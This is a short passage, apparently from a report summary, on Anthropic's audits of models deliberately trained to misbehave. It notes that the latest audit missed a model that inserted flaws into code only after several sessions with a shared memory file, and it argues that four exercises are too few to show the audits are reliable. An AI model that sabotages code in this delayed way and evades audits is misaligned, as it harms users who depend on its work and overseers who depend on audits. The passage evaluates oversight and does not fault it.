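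The report also describes a direct test of whether Anthropic's audits catch misaligned models. Anthropic has run four exercises in which it audited models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The audit missed the model in the latest exercise, which put flaws into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic concludes that its assessment may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the audit and in the company's own use of the model. Four exercises are too few to show that the audits are reliable, because even if the audits had caught all four models, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would have been 53%.
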